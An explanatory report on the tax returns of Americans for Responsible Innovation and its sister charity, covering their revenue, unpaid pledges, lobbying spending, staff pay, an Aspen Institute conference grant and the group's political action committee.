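# Americans for Responsible Innovation's tax returns: revenue, lobbying, staff and backers

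## What ARI is and what its tax returns have to disclose

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that works on artificial intelligence policy. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a tech entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. Carson is its president and Gastfriend its executive director. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* gives the group's mission as helping US policymakers develop a "thoughtful governance framework" that protects the public from harm while still fostering innovation. Its ten principles include maintaining America's lead, "building regulatory muscle", avoiding regulatory capture and regulating according to risk. In Congress it seeks bipartisan AI safety legislation, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*. It also opposes a federal ban on state AI regulation, and helped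 to organise a letter against one that 260 state lawmakers signed, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats.

ARI depends on donations. Its annual tax returns disclose a good deal about how much it raises but, because of donor privacy rules, almost nothing about who gives the money.

### Two legal bodies

ARI is a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code. It pays no income tax on the gifts it receives, and it may lobby without a set limit as long as the lobbying serves its social welfare purpose. It may also take part in election campaigns if this is not its main activity. Donors cannot claim a charitable deduction for gifts to a 501(c)(4), and Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits, lists ARI as ineligible for tax-deductible contributions.

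Donors to a 501(c)(3), or charity, may deduct their gifts, but the charity must stay out of election campaigns and may lobby only within limits. If it opts for the tax code's numerical test, it may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends each year on its exempt purposes, and smaller shares of anything above that, with a ceiling of $1 million a year on lobbying. Otherwise, lobbying must not become a "substantial part" of its activities, a phrase the code doesn't define.

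Many advocacy groups therefore run both a charity, which collects deductible gifts and pays for research and education, and a 501(c)(4), which lobbies. The arrangement also suits private foundations, because they can give to a public charity with little paperwork. When a private foundation gives to a 501(c)(4), it must monitor and report on how the grant is used, and it may not earmark the money for lobbying.

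ARI's charity is the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI). Its first return, republished by the IRS data website Siviq, covers a period beginning on 10 January 2024. Holdings' directory entry *Center For Responsible Innovation Ltd* dates CRI's tax-exemption ruling to July 2024. CRI describes its work as AI policy research and "nonpartisan educational programming", and reported no lobbying in 2024. Carson is also president of CRI, Gastfriend is its executive director, and its return lists ARI's website.

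ARI and CRI are sister organisations in the everyday sense, but each answered "no" to the tax form's question about related organisations. Those answers may be correct. Two nonprofits count as related on the form when one controls the other or the same people control both, typically through a majority of the board. On the 2024 returns, Carson is the only person on both three-member boards. As a result, neither group had to file Schedule R, which reports money passing between related organisations. The balance sheets do show that ARI owed CRI $110,283 at the end of 2024.

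ARI also has a political action committee, ARI PAC, which can give money to candidates. The PAC reports separately to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and an FEC (2026) filing covers its finances from 14 May to 3 June 2026. ARI itself reported no campaign activity on its tax returns for 2023 and 2024.

### The parts of Form 990

*How to Vet a Nonprofit Before You Donate* (Amenabar, 2026) explains that most tax-exempt organisations must send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a financial disclosure, Form 990, every year. The form is more a financial report for the public than a tax bill. The first page of the 2024 form is marked "Open to Public Inspection", as *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) from MIRI, another AI nonprofit, shows.

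Filers report revenue in Part VIII, where they separate gifts from fees and investment income. They then sort the gifts into membership dues, government grants, money from related organisations, and "all other contributions". ARI and CRI put all their gifts in the last category, which rules out membership dues and government grants but doesn't show whether a given sum came from a foundation, a company or a person.

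Part IX sets out spending in a grid. Each row is a kind of cost, such as salaries, rent or legal fees, and the columns divide that cost between program services (the work the group exists to do), management, and fundraising. Dividing costs this way takes judgement, for example about how much of an executive's week went on policy and how much on administration.

The "Lobbying" row in Part IX covers only fees to outside lobbyists. The wages of employees who lobby are counted under salaries, so no line gives the full cost of lobbying. A charity that lobbies has to total its lobbying on a separate schedule, but a 501(c)(4) that collects no dues generally does not, even though it may lobby far more. The quarterly lobbying reports to Congress use other definitions. The U.S. Senate database of those reports lists ARI as its own client, which is how an organisation with in-house lobbyists registers.

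In Part VII, the filer names every director and officer, paid or unpaid. It also names "key employees", who earn more than $150,000 and are responsible for a substantial share of the organisation, and up to five other employees who earn more than $100,000. The pay listed is the amount on each person's wage statement for the calendar year, so it understates the annual salary of anyone who joined partway through, as two of the people on ARI's 2024 list did. The filer also lists the five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000, so a consultant who received $95,000 would not be named.

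The balance sheet, Part X, lists what the organisation owned and owed on the first and last days of the year. Its net assets are what it owned minus what it owed. Filers split these into unrestricted net assets, which the organisation may spend as it chooses, and money that a donor has reserved for a later time or a set purpose.

The IRS examines few returns closely, so a return's reliability depends largely on the accounts behind it. An outside auditor examined the 2024 accounts of ARI and CRI, and ARI's audited expenses match those on its return to the dollar. ARI's 2023 accounts were not audited.

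### Revenue that has not arrived

Both groups use accrual accounting, which means they record income when a donor promises it or when they earn it, whether or not the cash has arrived. Suppose that in June 2030 a foundation promises an imaginary group $600,000 with no conditions, half payable at once and half in June 2031. The group has no other income and spends $300,000 a year.

| | 2030 | 2031 |
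|---|---|---|
| Cash received | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Revenue on Form 990 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Expenses | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Surplus or deficit | +$300,000 | −$300,000 |
| Pledge receivable at year-end | $300,000 | $0 |
| Unrestricted net assets at year-end | $0 | $0 |

The group operated the same way in both years, but its finances looked very strong on paper in the first and very weak in the second. The unpaid half of the grant is a pledge receivable. It counts as an asset in December 2030, but the group cannot use it to pay that month's rent. It belongs to restricted net assets because the donor set it aside for the following year. Accountants would also discount the later payment slightly, which the table ignores.

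A grant with conditions counts as revenue only once the conditions are met. If the foundation had required the group to raise a matching sum first, the second $300,000 would not have counted until the group had raised that sum. The revenue on a Form 990 can therefore leave out money a donor intends to give, as well as include money the group has not yet received.

ARI and CRI both ended 2024 with pledges they had not yet collected, so neither group's revenue for that year equals the money it received. A drop in revenue in 2025 would not by itself show that donors had left.

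### Donor names

Nonprofits list large contributors on Schedule B, usually those who gave at least $5,000 in a year. A publicly supported charity, including one in its first five years, may instead use a threshold of 2% of the year's contributions if that is higher. For CRI in 2024, that was about $92,500.

A charity must give the IRS the name and address of each large donor and the amount of the gift, but the IRS may not make the names public. The tax code sets this requirement for charities. For most other exempt groups, the requirement to name donors came from a Treasury regulation, which Treasury could change without Congress. Treasury first tried to remove it in 2018 through an IRS procedure, but a federal court in Montana set that procedure aside the next year because the public had no chance to comment. Treasury then went through the full rulemaking process and issued a final rule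 in May 2020. Under that rule, a 501(c)(4) must still report the amount of each large gift but generally doesn't have to report the donor's name or address, though it must keep them on file in case the IRS asks.

So the IRS should know who CRI's largest donors are, but it may not know who ARI's are. The public can't learn either from the returns. In the Siviq copy of ARI's 2024 return, every Schedule B field, including the contributor's name and the amount, reads "RESTRICTED", so a reader can't tell how many donors the entry covers. The other two returns look the same. This goes further than the law requires, since the law protects only names, addresses and other identifying details. A copy that ARI itself provides should include the amounts, except where an amount would identify the donor.

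The form leaves out the names of ARI's supporters, but ARI names several of them on its website. It also states there that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or non-US entities. Readers can neither confirm nor refute that claim from the public returns.

Treasury defended the 2020 rule mostly on administrative grounds. It argued that the IRS did not need the names for its routine work on these groups, that collecting them took time on both sides, and that any list in a government file can leak. In 2012 opponents of the National Organization for Marriage published donor names from a Schedule B that an IRS employee had released by mistake, and the government later paid $50,000 to settle the group's lawsuit. There is also a constitutional argument based on freedom of association. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership list of a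 civil rights group whose members had lost jobs and faced threats after exposure. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) it struck down California's demand that charities give the state their Schedule B. The case for secrecy is stronger for individuals who back unpopular causes than for a large grantmaker that publishes its own grants.

Critics reply that people cannot weigh a group's advocacy without knowing who pays for it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes this argument about AI, reporting that ahead of the 2026 midterms a small set of companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors. That complaint concerns the industry's election spending, whereas ARI advocates regulation and its returns so far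 show no campaign activity. But the rule that lets an industry-backed 501(c)(4) withhold its donors' names also covers ARI.

US law bars foreign nationals from spending on American elections, and opponents of the 2020 rule also argued that violations would become harder to find once the IRS stopped collecting names. Treasury answered that the IRS is not responsible for enforcing election law, and that tax confidentiality largely prevents it from sharing the names with the agencies that are. In July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee took up bills that would make tax-exempt groups disclose foreign funding, according to *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills* (Cohn, 2026).

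### Which returns exist

ARI has filed returns for 2023 and 2024, and CRI has filed one for 2024, its first year. ARI's 2023 return covers only four months, from 1 September to 31 December, so growth rates based on it, such as the 945% rise in revenue that Siviq displays, compare four months with a full year.

An organisation whose year ends in December must file by 15 May and can get an automatic six-month extension, to 15 November. According to the Siviq copy, ARI submitted its 2023 return on 10 April 2025, almost five months after the extended deadline. The notes to the return don't include a reason for the delay. CRI filed its 2024 return on 16 November 2025, a day before its extended deadline, which fell on Monday the 17th because the 15th was a Saturday. ARI's 2024 return mentions an April 2025 pay review, so ARI must have finished the return after that.

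Public copies lag further behind. Cause IQ posted ARI's 2023 return on 6 June 2025, eight weeks after ARI filed it, and still had nothing newer in May 2026. Siviq had the 2024 return by June 2026.

ARI's return for 2025 was due on 15 May 2026, or on 16 November with an extension. A search on 6 December 2026 found no public copy, but it did not cover the IRS's database or ARI's page in ProPublica's, so a copy may already be available there. If ARI used the full extension, it filed less than three weeks before the search. Anyone can also ask ARI for the return, because exempt organisations must provide their three most recent returns on request.

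## Revenue: what was promised and what was received

ARI reported revenue of $5.24 million for 2024, about twice what it spent. But 59% of that revenue was pledges that donors had not yet paid. Not counting those pledges, ARI took in less than it spent, and it ended the year with enough cash for about five weeks of spending.

### ARI's first two returns

| | 2023 (September–December) | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
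| Revenue | $501,673 | $5,244,469 |
| Expenses | $23,064 | $2,592,128 |
| Surplus | $478,609 | $2,652,341 |
| Pledges receivable at year-end | $0 | $3,100,000 |
| Cash and savings at year-end | $496,629 | $265,428 |
| Unrestricted net assets at year-end | $478,609 | $30,427 |

Almost all the revenue in both years came from gifts, which totaled $500,100 in 2023 and $5,235,582 in 2024. The rest was investment income. One of the 2024 gifts was $20,382 in publicly traded securities, according to Siviq's copy of the return.

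Revenue in 2024 was 10.5 times the 2023 figure, partly because the 2023 return covers only four months. ARI had no employees during those months and spent less than $6,000 a month. Monthly revenue rose from about $125,000 to $437,000, or 3.5 times the 2023 rate. Without the unpaid pledges, the 2024 figure was $179,000 a month, only 1.4 times the 2023 rate.

Even the monthly comparison is unreliable, because the $500,100 total looks like one or two large founding gifts, which a new group can't expect every four months. Expenses grew 112-fold, mostly because ARI had barely begun operating in 2023. Treating 2024 as ARI's first full year makes more sense than calculating a growth rate from these two returns.

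Impala, a database for grantmakers and grant seekers, lists ARI's 2023 revenue of $501,700 and spending of $23,100 under "filing year 2024". A reader who took these for 2024 figures would understate ARI's revenue that year by 90%.

### The cash behind the 2024 revenue

ARI had no pledges outstanding at the start of 2024 and $3,100,000 at the end, so under accrual accounting the whole $3,100,000 counted as revenue that year. ARI had received the other $2,144,469 of its $5,244,469 in total revenue by the end of the year. It spent $2,592,128, which was $447,659 more than it had received.

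That shortfall explains almost all of the fall in unrestricted net assets:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted net assets, start of 2024 | $478,609 |
| Revenue excluding unpaid pledges | +$2,144,469 |
| Expenses | −$2,592,128 |
| Unrealised loss on investments | −$524 |
| Prior-period adjustment | +$1 |
| Unrestricted net assets, end of 2024 | $30,427 |

ARI therefore used up nearly all of its 2023 surplus. The $3.1 million counts as restricted net assets, and the return doesn't show when the donors were due to pay. The figure is a round sum, without the discount usually applied to pledges due more than a year ahead, which suggests most of the money was due in 2025. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a two-year grant of $3 million to ARI, which may account for part of the $3.1 million.

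Cash and savings fell by $231,201, about half as much as unrestricted net assets. ARI had put off some payments. At the end of the year it had $173,390 in unpaid bills and accrued costs, up from $18,020, and it owed CRI $110,283. These debts totaled $283,673, slightly more than the $265,428 ARI held in cash and savings.

### ARI's financial health

ARI spent an average of about $216,000 a month in 2024. At that rate, its cash and savings would have lasted five weeks. They would probably have run out sooner, since ARI hired senior staff in May and June and was likely spending more by December. Its unrestricted net assets would have covered four days of average spending. Advisers to nonprofits often recommend a reserve of at least three months' spending.

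ARI was thus relying on its donors to pay on time. If a large payment had arrived a few months late, ARI might have had to borrow, cut costs or ask another donor for help.

The organisation was still solvent, with total net assets of $3,130,427. The pledges alone would have covered 14 months of spending at the 2024 rate, and a written promise from a large foundation is usually a safe asset. The balance sheet also shows only the position on 31 December, and a payment could have arrived the following week. Low reserves are common in young organisations whose donors pay in yearly instalments.

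ARI's surplus is a poor guide to how much money it received. Siviq ranks ARI's net margin, the share of revenue left after expenses, above that of 86% of similar nonprofits, but the margin was 51% only when the pledges were counted and was negative without them.

### CRI's first return

CRI was in a much stronger cash position. On its first return, which covers January 10 to December 31, 2024, it reported revenue of $4,631,047, of which $4,625,300 was gifts and the rest investment income. It had no employees and paid none of its directors or executives.

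Donors still owed CRI $1,500,000 at the end of the year, so it had received $3,131,047 of its revenue. The unpaid sum equals half of a two-year, $3 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for CRI. CRI's expenses were $954,332. It finished the year with $2,566,432 in cash and savings, nearly ten times ARI's balance, and had unrestricted net assets of $2,176,715.

ARI could not freely draw on CRI's reserves. A charity may pay a 501(c)(4) for research or education, but it must ensure the money serves charitable purposes, and the charity's own lobbying limits still apply. The reserves could cover some of ARI's research costs, such as policy analysts, but could not replace the gifts that pay for most of its lobbying.

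### The Aspen Institute grant

CRI made one grant in 2024, of $935,000, to the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that runs policy conferences. The grant accounted for 98% of CRI's spending. The other $19,332 paid for outside services, office costs and accounting.

The return gives the purpose of the grant only as "general support", but CRI wrote in a note on how it monitored the money that it had reviewed Aspen's proposal and "attended the events in which the expenses were used", according to Siviq's copy. These events were probably conferences on AI for members of Congress. Aspen Institute's *Congressional Program* describes a series, begun in 1983, in which lawmakers meet experts off the record.

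Congressional travel records confirm that CRI helped pay for at least one of them. In a letter to Representative James McGovern, the House Committee on Ethics (2025) approved a trip to Málaga and Seville from 26 to 31 May 2025 and named Aspen and CRI as its sponsors. Aspen had invited 21 House members to the conference, which covered competition with China, jobs, cybersecurity, energy and military uses of AI. According to the attached paperwork, CRI "provided grant funding for the program" and had no part in organising it.

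Aspen Institute's *AI and America's Place in the World* (2025), the file for Representative Adam Smith's place at the same conference, includes the invitation. Aspen chose the attendees, barred lobbyists, congressional staff and journalists, and offered to cover business-class flights, meals and lodging. The agenda listed Carson, under his CRI title, as a speaker on a panel about AI's energy demands and in the closing session, where he was to offer recommendations for US policymakers.

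ARI could not have sponsored this trip because it employs lobbyists. House rules generally forbid members to accept a trip of several days from any organisation, other than a university, that does so. CRI, by contrast, reported no staff and no lobbying in 2024.

The records don't show how much CRI contributed to the Spanish conference, so the link to the 2024 grant is an inference, though CRI's balance sheet supports it. CRI had $500,000 in unpaid bills at the end of 2024. All its costs apart from the grant came to $19,332, so it must have owed at least $480,000 of that to Aspen. CRI had recorded the full grant as a 2024 expense with about half still unpaid, which would fit a conference the following May. CRI could also have made a separate grant in 2025, which would appear on its next return.

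The earlier half may have gone towards a similar conference in Bellagio, Italy, in April 2024, which 22 members of Congress attended. Aspen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the conference report, includes Carson among the "foundation representatives", with people from the Rockefeller, Kettering and Park foundations. But it lists him as president of the University of Tulsa, and the participant list doesn't mention CRI, which was then three months old, so the evidence for Bellagio is much weaker than for Spain.

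### Why there are two separate returns

ARI and CRI are separate corporations with their own tax numbers, and each must file its own Form 990. The IRS allows some affiliated nonprofits to file a group return, but a charity and a 501(c)(4) can't share one, so the two groups would have filed separately even if they had told the IRS they were related. Their auditors also examined each group's accounts separately.

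They told the IRS that they were not, but that answer is questionable. The test is control at any time in the year, which usually means the power to appoint or remove most of the board. Under the IRS instructions for Form 990, one organisation also controls another if most of the second one's directors are directors, officers, employees or agents of the first.

At the end of 2024 the boards were as follows:

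| ARI's directors | Position at CRI |
|---|---|
| Brad Carson | Director, president and treasurer |
| Eric Gastfriend | Executive director |
| Thomas Adelson | None listed |

| CRI's directors | Position at ARI |
|---|---|
| Brad Carson | Director and president |
| Jennifer Bennett | None listed |
| Terence Hagans | None listed |

Only Carson sat on both boards, which supports answering "no". But Gastfriend was also CRI's executive director and signed its return as an officer, so two of ARI's three directors held senior positions at CRI. On a literal reading of the instructions, CRI therefore controlled ARI.

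ARI explained in its return that it had started with one director and added two more. Adelson joined in December 2024, so the original director was presumably Carson or Gastfriend. Either way, ARI's only director would also have been a senior figure at CRI once he took up his post there.

"Yes" looks like the better answer, because the test in the instructions is based on positions held, not hours worked. But there is a case for "no". Nothing in the returns shows that CRI could appoint or remove ARI's directors, CRI had no staff to run another organisation, and Gastfriend's unpaid work for CRI averaged one hour a week. The outside accountants who prepared both returns may have concluded that CRI was not ARI's parent in any practical sense.

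Answering "yes" would have made the connection easier to see without changing either group's revenue. Each group would have named the other on Schedule R and might have had to describe the money passing between them. CRI would also have had to disclose what ARI paid Gastfriend. As it is, CRI's return shows no pay for its executive director and doesn't indicate that ARI employs him full time.

### Combined revenue

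Added together, the two groups had revenue of $9,875,516 in 2024, or about $9.88 million.

| 2024 | ARI | CRI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5,244,469 | $4,631,047 | $9,875,516 |
| Pledges not yet paid | $3,100,000 | $1,500,000 | $4,600,000 |
| Revenue excluding unpaid pledges | $2,144,469 | $3,131,047 | $5,275,516 |
| Expenses | $2,592,128 | $954,332 | $3,546,460 |
| Cash and savings at year-end | $265,428 | $2,566,432 | $2,831,860 |

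Almost none of this revenue can have been counted twice. A grant from one group to the other would be double counted, because both the original gift and the grant would count as revenue. But CRI's only grant went to Aspen, and ARI gave other organisations a total of $3,198. Even if all of that had gone to CRI, the combined figure would be too high by less than 0.1%.

The $110,283 that ARI owed CRI doesn't affect the revenue total either. It is a liability on ARI's balance sheet and an asset on CRI's, so it cancels out when the two are combined. The returns don't explain how the debt arose. Shared costs would more likely have left CRI owing ARI, since ARI had the staff and CRI had none. ARI may have received money meant for CRI and not yet passed it on. If the debt was a loan, CRI would have needed to ensure that it wasn't subsidising ARI's lobbying.

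### The missing 2025 figures

Neither group's 2025 return was found as of 6 December 2026. ARI's 2025 revenue will exclude the $3.1 million already counted in 2024. If ARI collected all of that money in 2025, received no new gifts, and spent and owed the same amounts as the year before, it would report a deficit of about $2.6 million even though its cash had risen from $265,000 to about $773,000.

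## Staff and lobbying: three measures of the same work

ARI had no employees in 2023 and eight in 2024. Pay and benefits became its largest cost, at $1,353,285, or 52% of spending. Much of that money went to people who lobby. ARI's filings contain three different figures for lobbying. It paid outside lobbyists $467,500 in 2024, spent $1,361,479 that year on a program called "advocacy and lobbying", and reported $230,000 of lobbying to Congress for one quarter. These figures overlap, so adding them would count some of the money more than once.

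### Staff and pay in 2024

The count of eight employees includes everyone who received a wage statement from ARI for 2024, including anyone who stayed only briefly. In a 2024 job advertisement, *Chief of Staff*, ARI said it expected to have eight to ten staff by December.

| Person | Post | Pay and benefits, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglass Calidas | Senior vice president of government affairs | $463,054 |
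| Satya Thallam | Senior vice president of government affairs, from May | $268,711 |
| Eric Gastfriend | Executive director | $260,860 |
| Adam Pastrich | Chief of staff, from June | $102,711 |
| Brad Carson | President, ten hours a week | $0 |

The four paid people in the table account for 81% of ARI's staff costs. The other four employees shared $167,221 in wages, or about $42,000 each, so they probably joined late in the year or worked part time.

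ARI paid its lobbyists more than its executive director. Calidas received 78% more than Gastfriend, and Thallam's pay for at most eight months works out to about $400,000 a year. Neither lobbyist received a bonus. Siviq ranks ARI's top pay above that of 94% of similar nonprofits and puts it at 8.8% of revenue. That percentage understates its share of the budget, because revenue included $3.1 million in unpaid pledges. Calidas's pay was 18% of ARI's spending.

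Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin, according to ARI's lobbying report for the third quarter of 2024 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). Thallam had been a senior counselor at the White House budget office and chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee. People with that government experience can also work for companies and lobbying firms, which helps explain the salaries, though the return doesn't name the employers ARI used for comparison.

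According to the return, an independent consultant compared ARI's pay with surveys and with similar organisations, then recommended salary ranges for the board to approve. But the latest review took place in April 2025, too late to have set 2024 pay, and the return gives no date for an earlier one. ARI had at most two directors until Thomas Adelson joined in December 2024. If they were Carson and Gastfriend, only Carson could have voted on Gastfriend's salary under ARI's conflict-of-interest policy.

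### Headcount in 2026

ARI has grown a lot since then. On 9 October 2026, its *Team* page listed 38 people, including both founders, a non-resident fellow and an assistant for the political action committee. About half had policy or research titles, and four worked in government affairs. Calidas was still listed, Thallam was not, and Pastrich had become vice president of operations.

The page doesn't separate ARI's staff from CRI's. CRI had no employees in 2024, but it may have hired some of the researchers since then. The page also lists the 38 people on the team on a single day, while the tax return counts everyone employed during the year.

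Even so, the payroll must be far larger than in 2024. The 36 people other than Carson and the fellow would cost more than ARI's entire 2024 budget unless their pay and benefits averaged less than $72,000 each.

In September 2026 ARI announced that it was hiring more staff for a new operation to track AI bills in all 50 states and advise state lawmakers, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026). Carson said that industry was already "investing heavily and moving fast" in the states.

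### What each lobbying figure covers

| Measure | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying fees on the tax return | $467,500 | 2024 | Payments to outside lobbyists |
| "Advocacy and lobbying" program | $1,361,479 | 2024 | Staff, consultants and other costs of advocacy to Congress and the executive branch |
| Quarterly lobbying report | $230,000 | July–September 2024 | Federal lobbying, as the Lobbying Disclosure Act defines it |

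The $467,500 equals ARI's payments to two Washington firms, $240,000 to Navigators Global and $227,500 to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. It doesn't include Calidas's and Thallam's pay, which totaled $731,765.

ARI paid a third firm, DLA Piper, $118,000 and described it as an "advocacy & policy consultant" rather than a lobbying consultant. The other two firms account for the whole lobbying line, so ARI must have recorded DLA Piper's fee elsewhere, almost certainly in the $263,197 of other professional fees labeled "advocacy & policy." The remaining $145,197 went to consultants who each received too little for ARI to have to name them.

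Advising a client on how a bill might develop isn't necessarily lobbying, so ARI may be right to report that work separately. But the lobbying figure then depends partly on how ARI classified its consultants.

ARI spent $1,361,479 on its advocacy program, 53% of its total spending. The rest of its program spending went to policy research ($542,431) and communications and coalitions ($179,970). ARI describes the advocacy program as building relationships with policymakers and their staff and pressing them to adopt its policies. Some of that work is lobbying under any definition, though an introductory meeting about how AI models work might not be.

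The return doesn't divide this program's costs into fees and salaries, so this breakdown is a rough estimate. The two lobbying firms' fees and the full pay of Calidas and Thallam add up to $1,199,265. That leaves $162,214 of the program's costs, enough to cover DLA Piper's fee and some travel and rent. If ARI did assign the costs this way, the program figure is close to an upper limit on its lobbying spending, because even a full-time lobbyist spends some hours on other work.

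For the quarterly reports, lobbying means contacting members of Congress, their staff or senior executive branch officials about legislation or policy, along with the research and planning behind those contacts. It doesn't include speeches, public testimony or campaigns that ask voters to call their representatives. Filers only have to give a good-faith estimate on the U.S. Senate form, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

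ARI used the form's Method A, which applies the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definitions. Some filers may instead use the tax code's definition, which includes state lobbying and appeals to the general public. If ARI keeps using Method A, its reports to Congress won't include spending on its new state operation. Readers would have to look for that spending in the states' lobbying records.

### Annual totals and the risk of double counting

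ARI has to report to Congress every quarter, so a full set of reports would give exact annual totals. A search in December 2026 found only ARI's report for the third quarter of 2024. The published totals come from secondary tallies, which differ.

By one unverified tally, ARI spent $1.08 million on lobbying in 2024 and $2.11 million in 2025, a total of $3.19 million. Legis1, a political data service, reports $2.81 million from April 2024 to about March 2026. Legis1's later start may explain some of the $380,000 difference. Neither source gives a separate total for 2026.

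Both tallies may count some money twice. An organisation with its own lobbyists must report its total lobbying expenses, which under the official guidance include fees to outside firms. Each firm also reports its fee as income from that client, so adding the firms' reports to the organisation's counts the fees twice.

ARI appears to have followed the guidance. Calidas and Thallam together cost about $217,000 a quarter. To reach the $230,000 in its third-quarter report without the outside firms' fees, ARI would have had to count all of both men's time as lobbying and then add overhead. The total is easier to explain if it includes those fees, which averaged between $117,000 and $148,000 a quarter, depending on when Navigators started work. That leaves about $80,000 to $115,000 for staff time and other costs.

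The $1.08 million figure for 2024 looks high by comparison. ARI's registration as a lobbying organisation took effect on 11 March 2024, and at the third-quarter rate it would have spent about $740,000 from then to the end of the year. Counting the firms' $467,500 twice would raise that to about $1.21 million. The $1.08 million figure lies between these two totals, so it could reflect partial double counting or higher spending in the second or fourth quarter.

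Legis1 lists $980,000 in payments to three outside firms but doesn't make clear whether its $2.81 million total already includes them. If Legis1 added these payments to the amounts in ARI's own reports, the correct total would be about $1.83 million. Either way, ARI was lobbying much more by 2025 than in its first year, but the exact growth rate is uncertain.

### The outside lobbyists

Kountoupes registered to lobby for ARI on 15 March 2024, four days after ARI's own registration, according to the U.S. Senate database. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists six of the firm's lobbyists on the account, with experience in both parties. Patrick Hayes had been chief of staff to Manchin, for whom Calidas had also worked. David Peluso had been chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who then chaired the House committee responsible for much technology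 policy.

Legis1 puts Kountoupes's total fees from ARI at $600,000. Subtracting the $227,500 on the 2024 return leaves about $372,500 for the period since, which would make Kountoupes ARI's largest known outside lobbying firm. Legis1 also lists $240,000 for Mindset Advocacy, which isn't among the contractors on the 2024 return. ARI either hired it later or paid it no more than $100,000 that year.

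Legis1 lists a total of $140,000 for Navigators, but ARI reported paying the firm $240,000 in 2024 alone. Legis1 may have missed some reports, or Navigators may have done some work that didn't count as lobbying under the disclosure law. In the second case, the lobbying figure on ARI's tax return is somewhat too high.

The newest firm on record is Neil Hill Global Strategies. Legis1 described its two lobbyists, Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones, as having "no prior congressional experience", and inferred that ARI was choosing technical expertise over connections. But the firm's *Lobbying Registration* shows that both had worked for Senator Maria Cantwell, Hale as her general counsel. Hale had also been staff director of the Senate small business committee, and Jones later ran legislative affairs for the White House science office and was chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission.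 Legis1 also dates the hiring to January 2026, although the registration took effect on 19 November 2025. These errors are another reason to treat Legis1's spending total with caution.

### Bills and issues

In the third quarter of 2024, ARI reported lobbying the House and Senate on "responsible governance" of AI and on the 2025 appropriations bill for the Commerce and Justice departments and science agencies. That bill funds the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which then housed the government's AI Safety Institute. The lobbying report lists no contact with executive branch agencies, even though ARI's tax return includes them in its advocacy program.

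Legis1 adds the TAKE IT DOWN Act and H.R. 1, both from 2025. The first made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required online platforms to remove them on request. H.R. 1 was the Republican budget bill. The House version included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove.

*Success Stories*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists both outcomes as victories for the group. ARI worked on both measures, but so did many others, including child-safety groups and state officials of both parties. Lobbying reports don't show how much credit ARI deserves, because they name the bills a filer worked on but not its position or spending on each.

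### How ARI's lobbying compares with the AI companies'

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI about $1.20 million, according to *OpenAI Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026), which draws on disclosures that CNBC reviewed. The growth rates it reports imply about $3.5 million for Anthropic and $2.2 million for OpenAI over the first half of the year. Anthropic therefore spent more in six months than either tally shows for ARI over roughly two years, though the periods don't match and ARI's lobbying may have grown in 2026.

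The gap is wider for the industry as a whole. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026. At that rate, they would match ARI's 2024 advocacy and lobbying budget in six days.

The number of lobbyists is similarly unbalanced. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found 3,570 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025. Microsoft used 63 of them and Meta 55. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of all lobbyist-client pairings. ARI's report for the third quarter of 2024 named two in-house lobbyists.

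These comparisons exaggerate the gap somewhat. ARI works almost entirely on AI, while large technology companies also lobby on taxes, trade, privacy and competition, and their disclosures don't show how much they spent on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady's count also includes people for whom AI was a small part of the job. The companies don't all want the same laws, so their combined spending doesn't measure opposition to ARI.

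### ARI's political action committee

Federal law bars corporations, including nonprofit ones like ARI, from giving money from their own treasuries to candidates for Congress. ARI PAC can give to candidates, using money that individuals donate for the purpose. The PAC reports its receipts and contributions to the FEC, and they don't count as ARI's revenue or as lobbying. It is separate from Public First Action, a larger political group that Carson also helps to run.

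ARI PAC played no part in the 2024 elections. It registered on 11 December 2024, five weeks after election day, and ProPublica's *Americans For Responsible Innovation Ltd. Political Action Committee (Ari Pac)* page shows no receipts or gifts for that election cycle.

It was active by 2026. ARI PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) gives these totals:

| 1 January to 3 June 2026 | Amount |
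|---|---|
| Cash at start | $19,530 |
| Receipts | $163,343 |
| Gifts to candidates and political committees | $107,000 |
| Operating costs | $2,277 |
| Cash at end | $73,596 |

These totals stop five months before the midterm elections, so the PAC's full spending for 2026 was probably higher.

Individuals gave $162,500 of the receipts, and the rest was a refund of expenses. A person may give a PAC no more than $5,000 a year, so at least thirty or so people must have donated. Four people gave $5,000 each between 14 May and 3 June. Three were employees of Adobe, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The fourth, a self-employed trader, had by then given $10,000 that year, and the PAC noted that it was refunding the excess.

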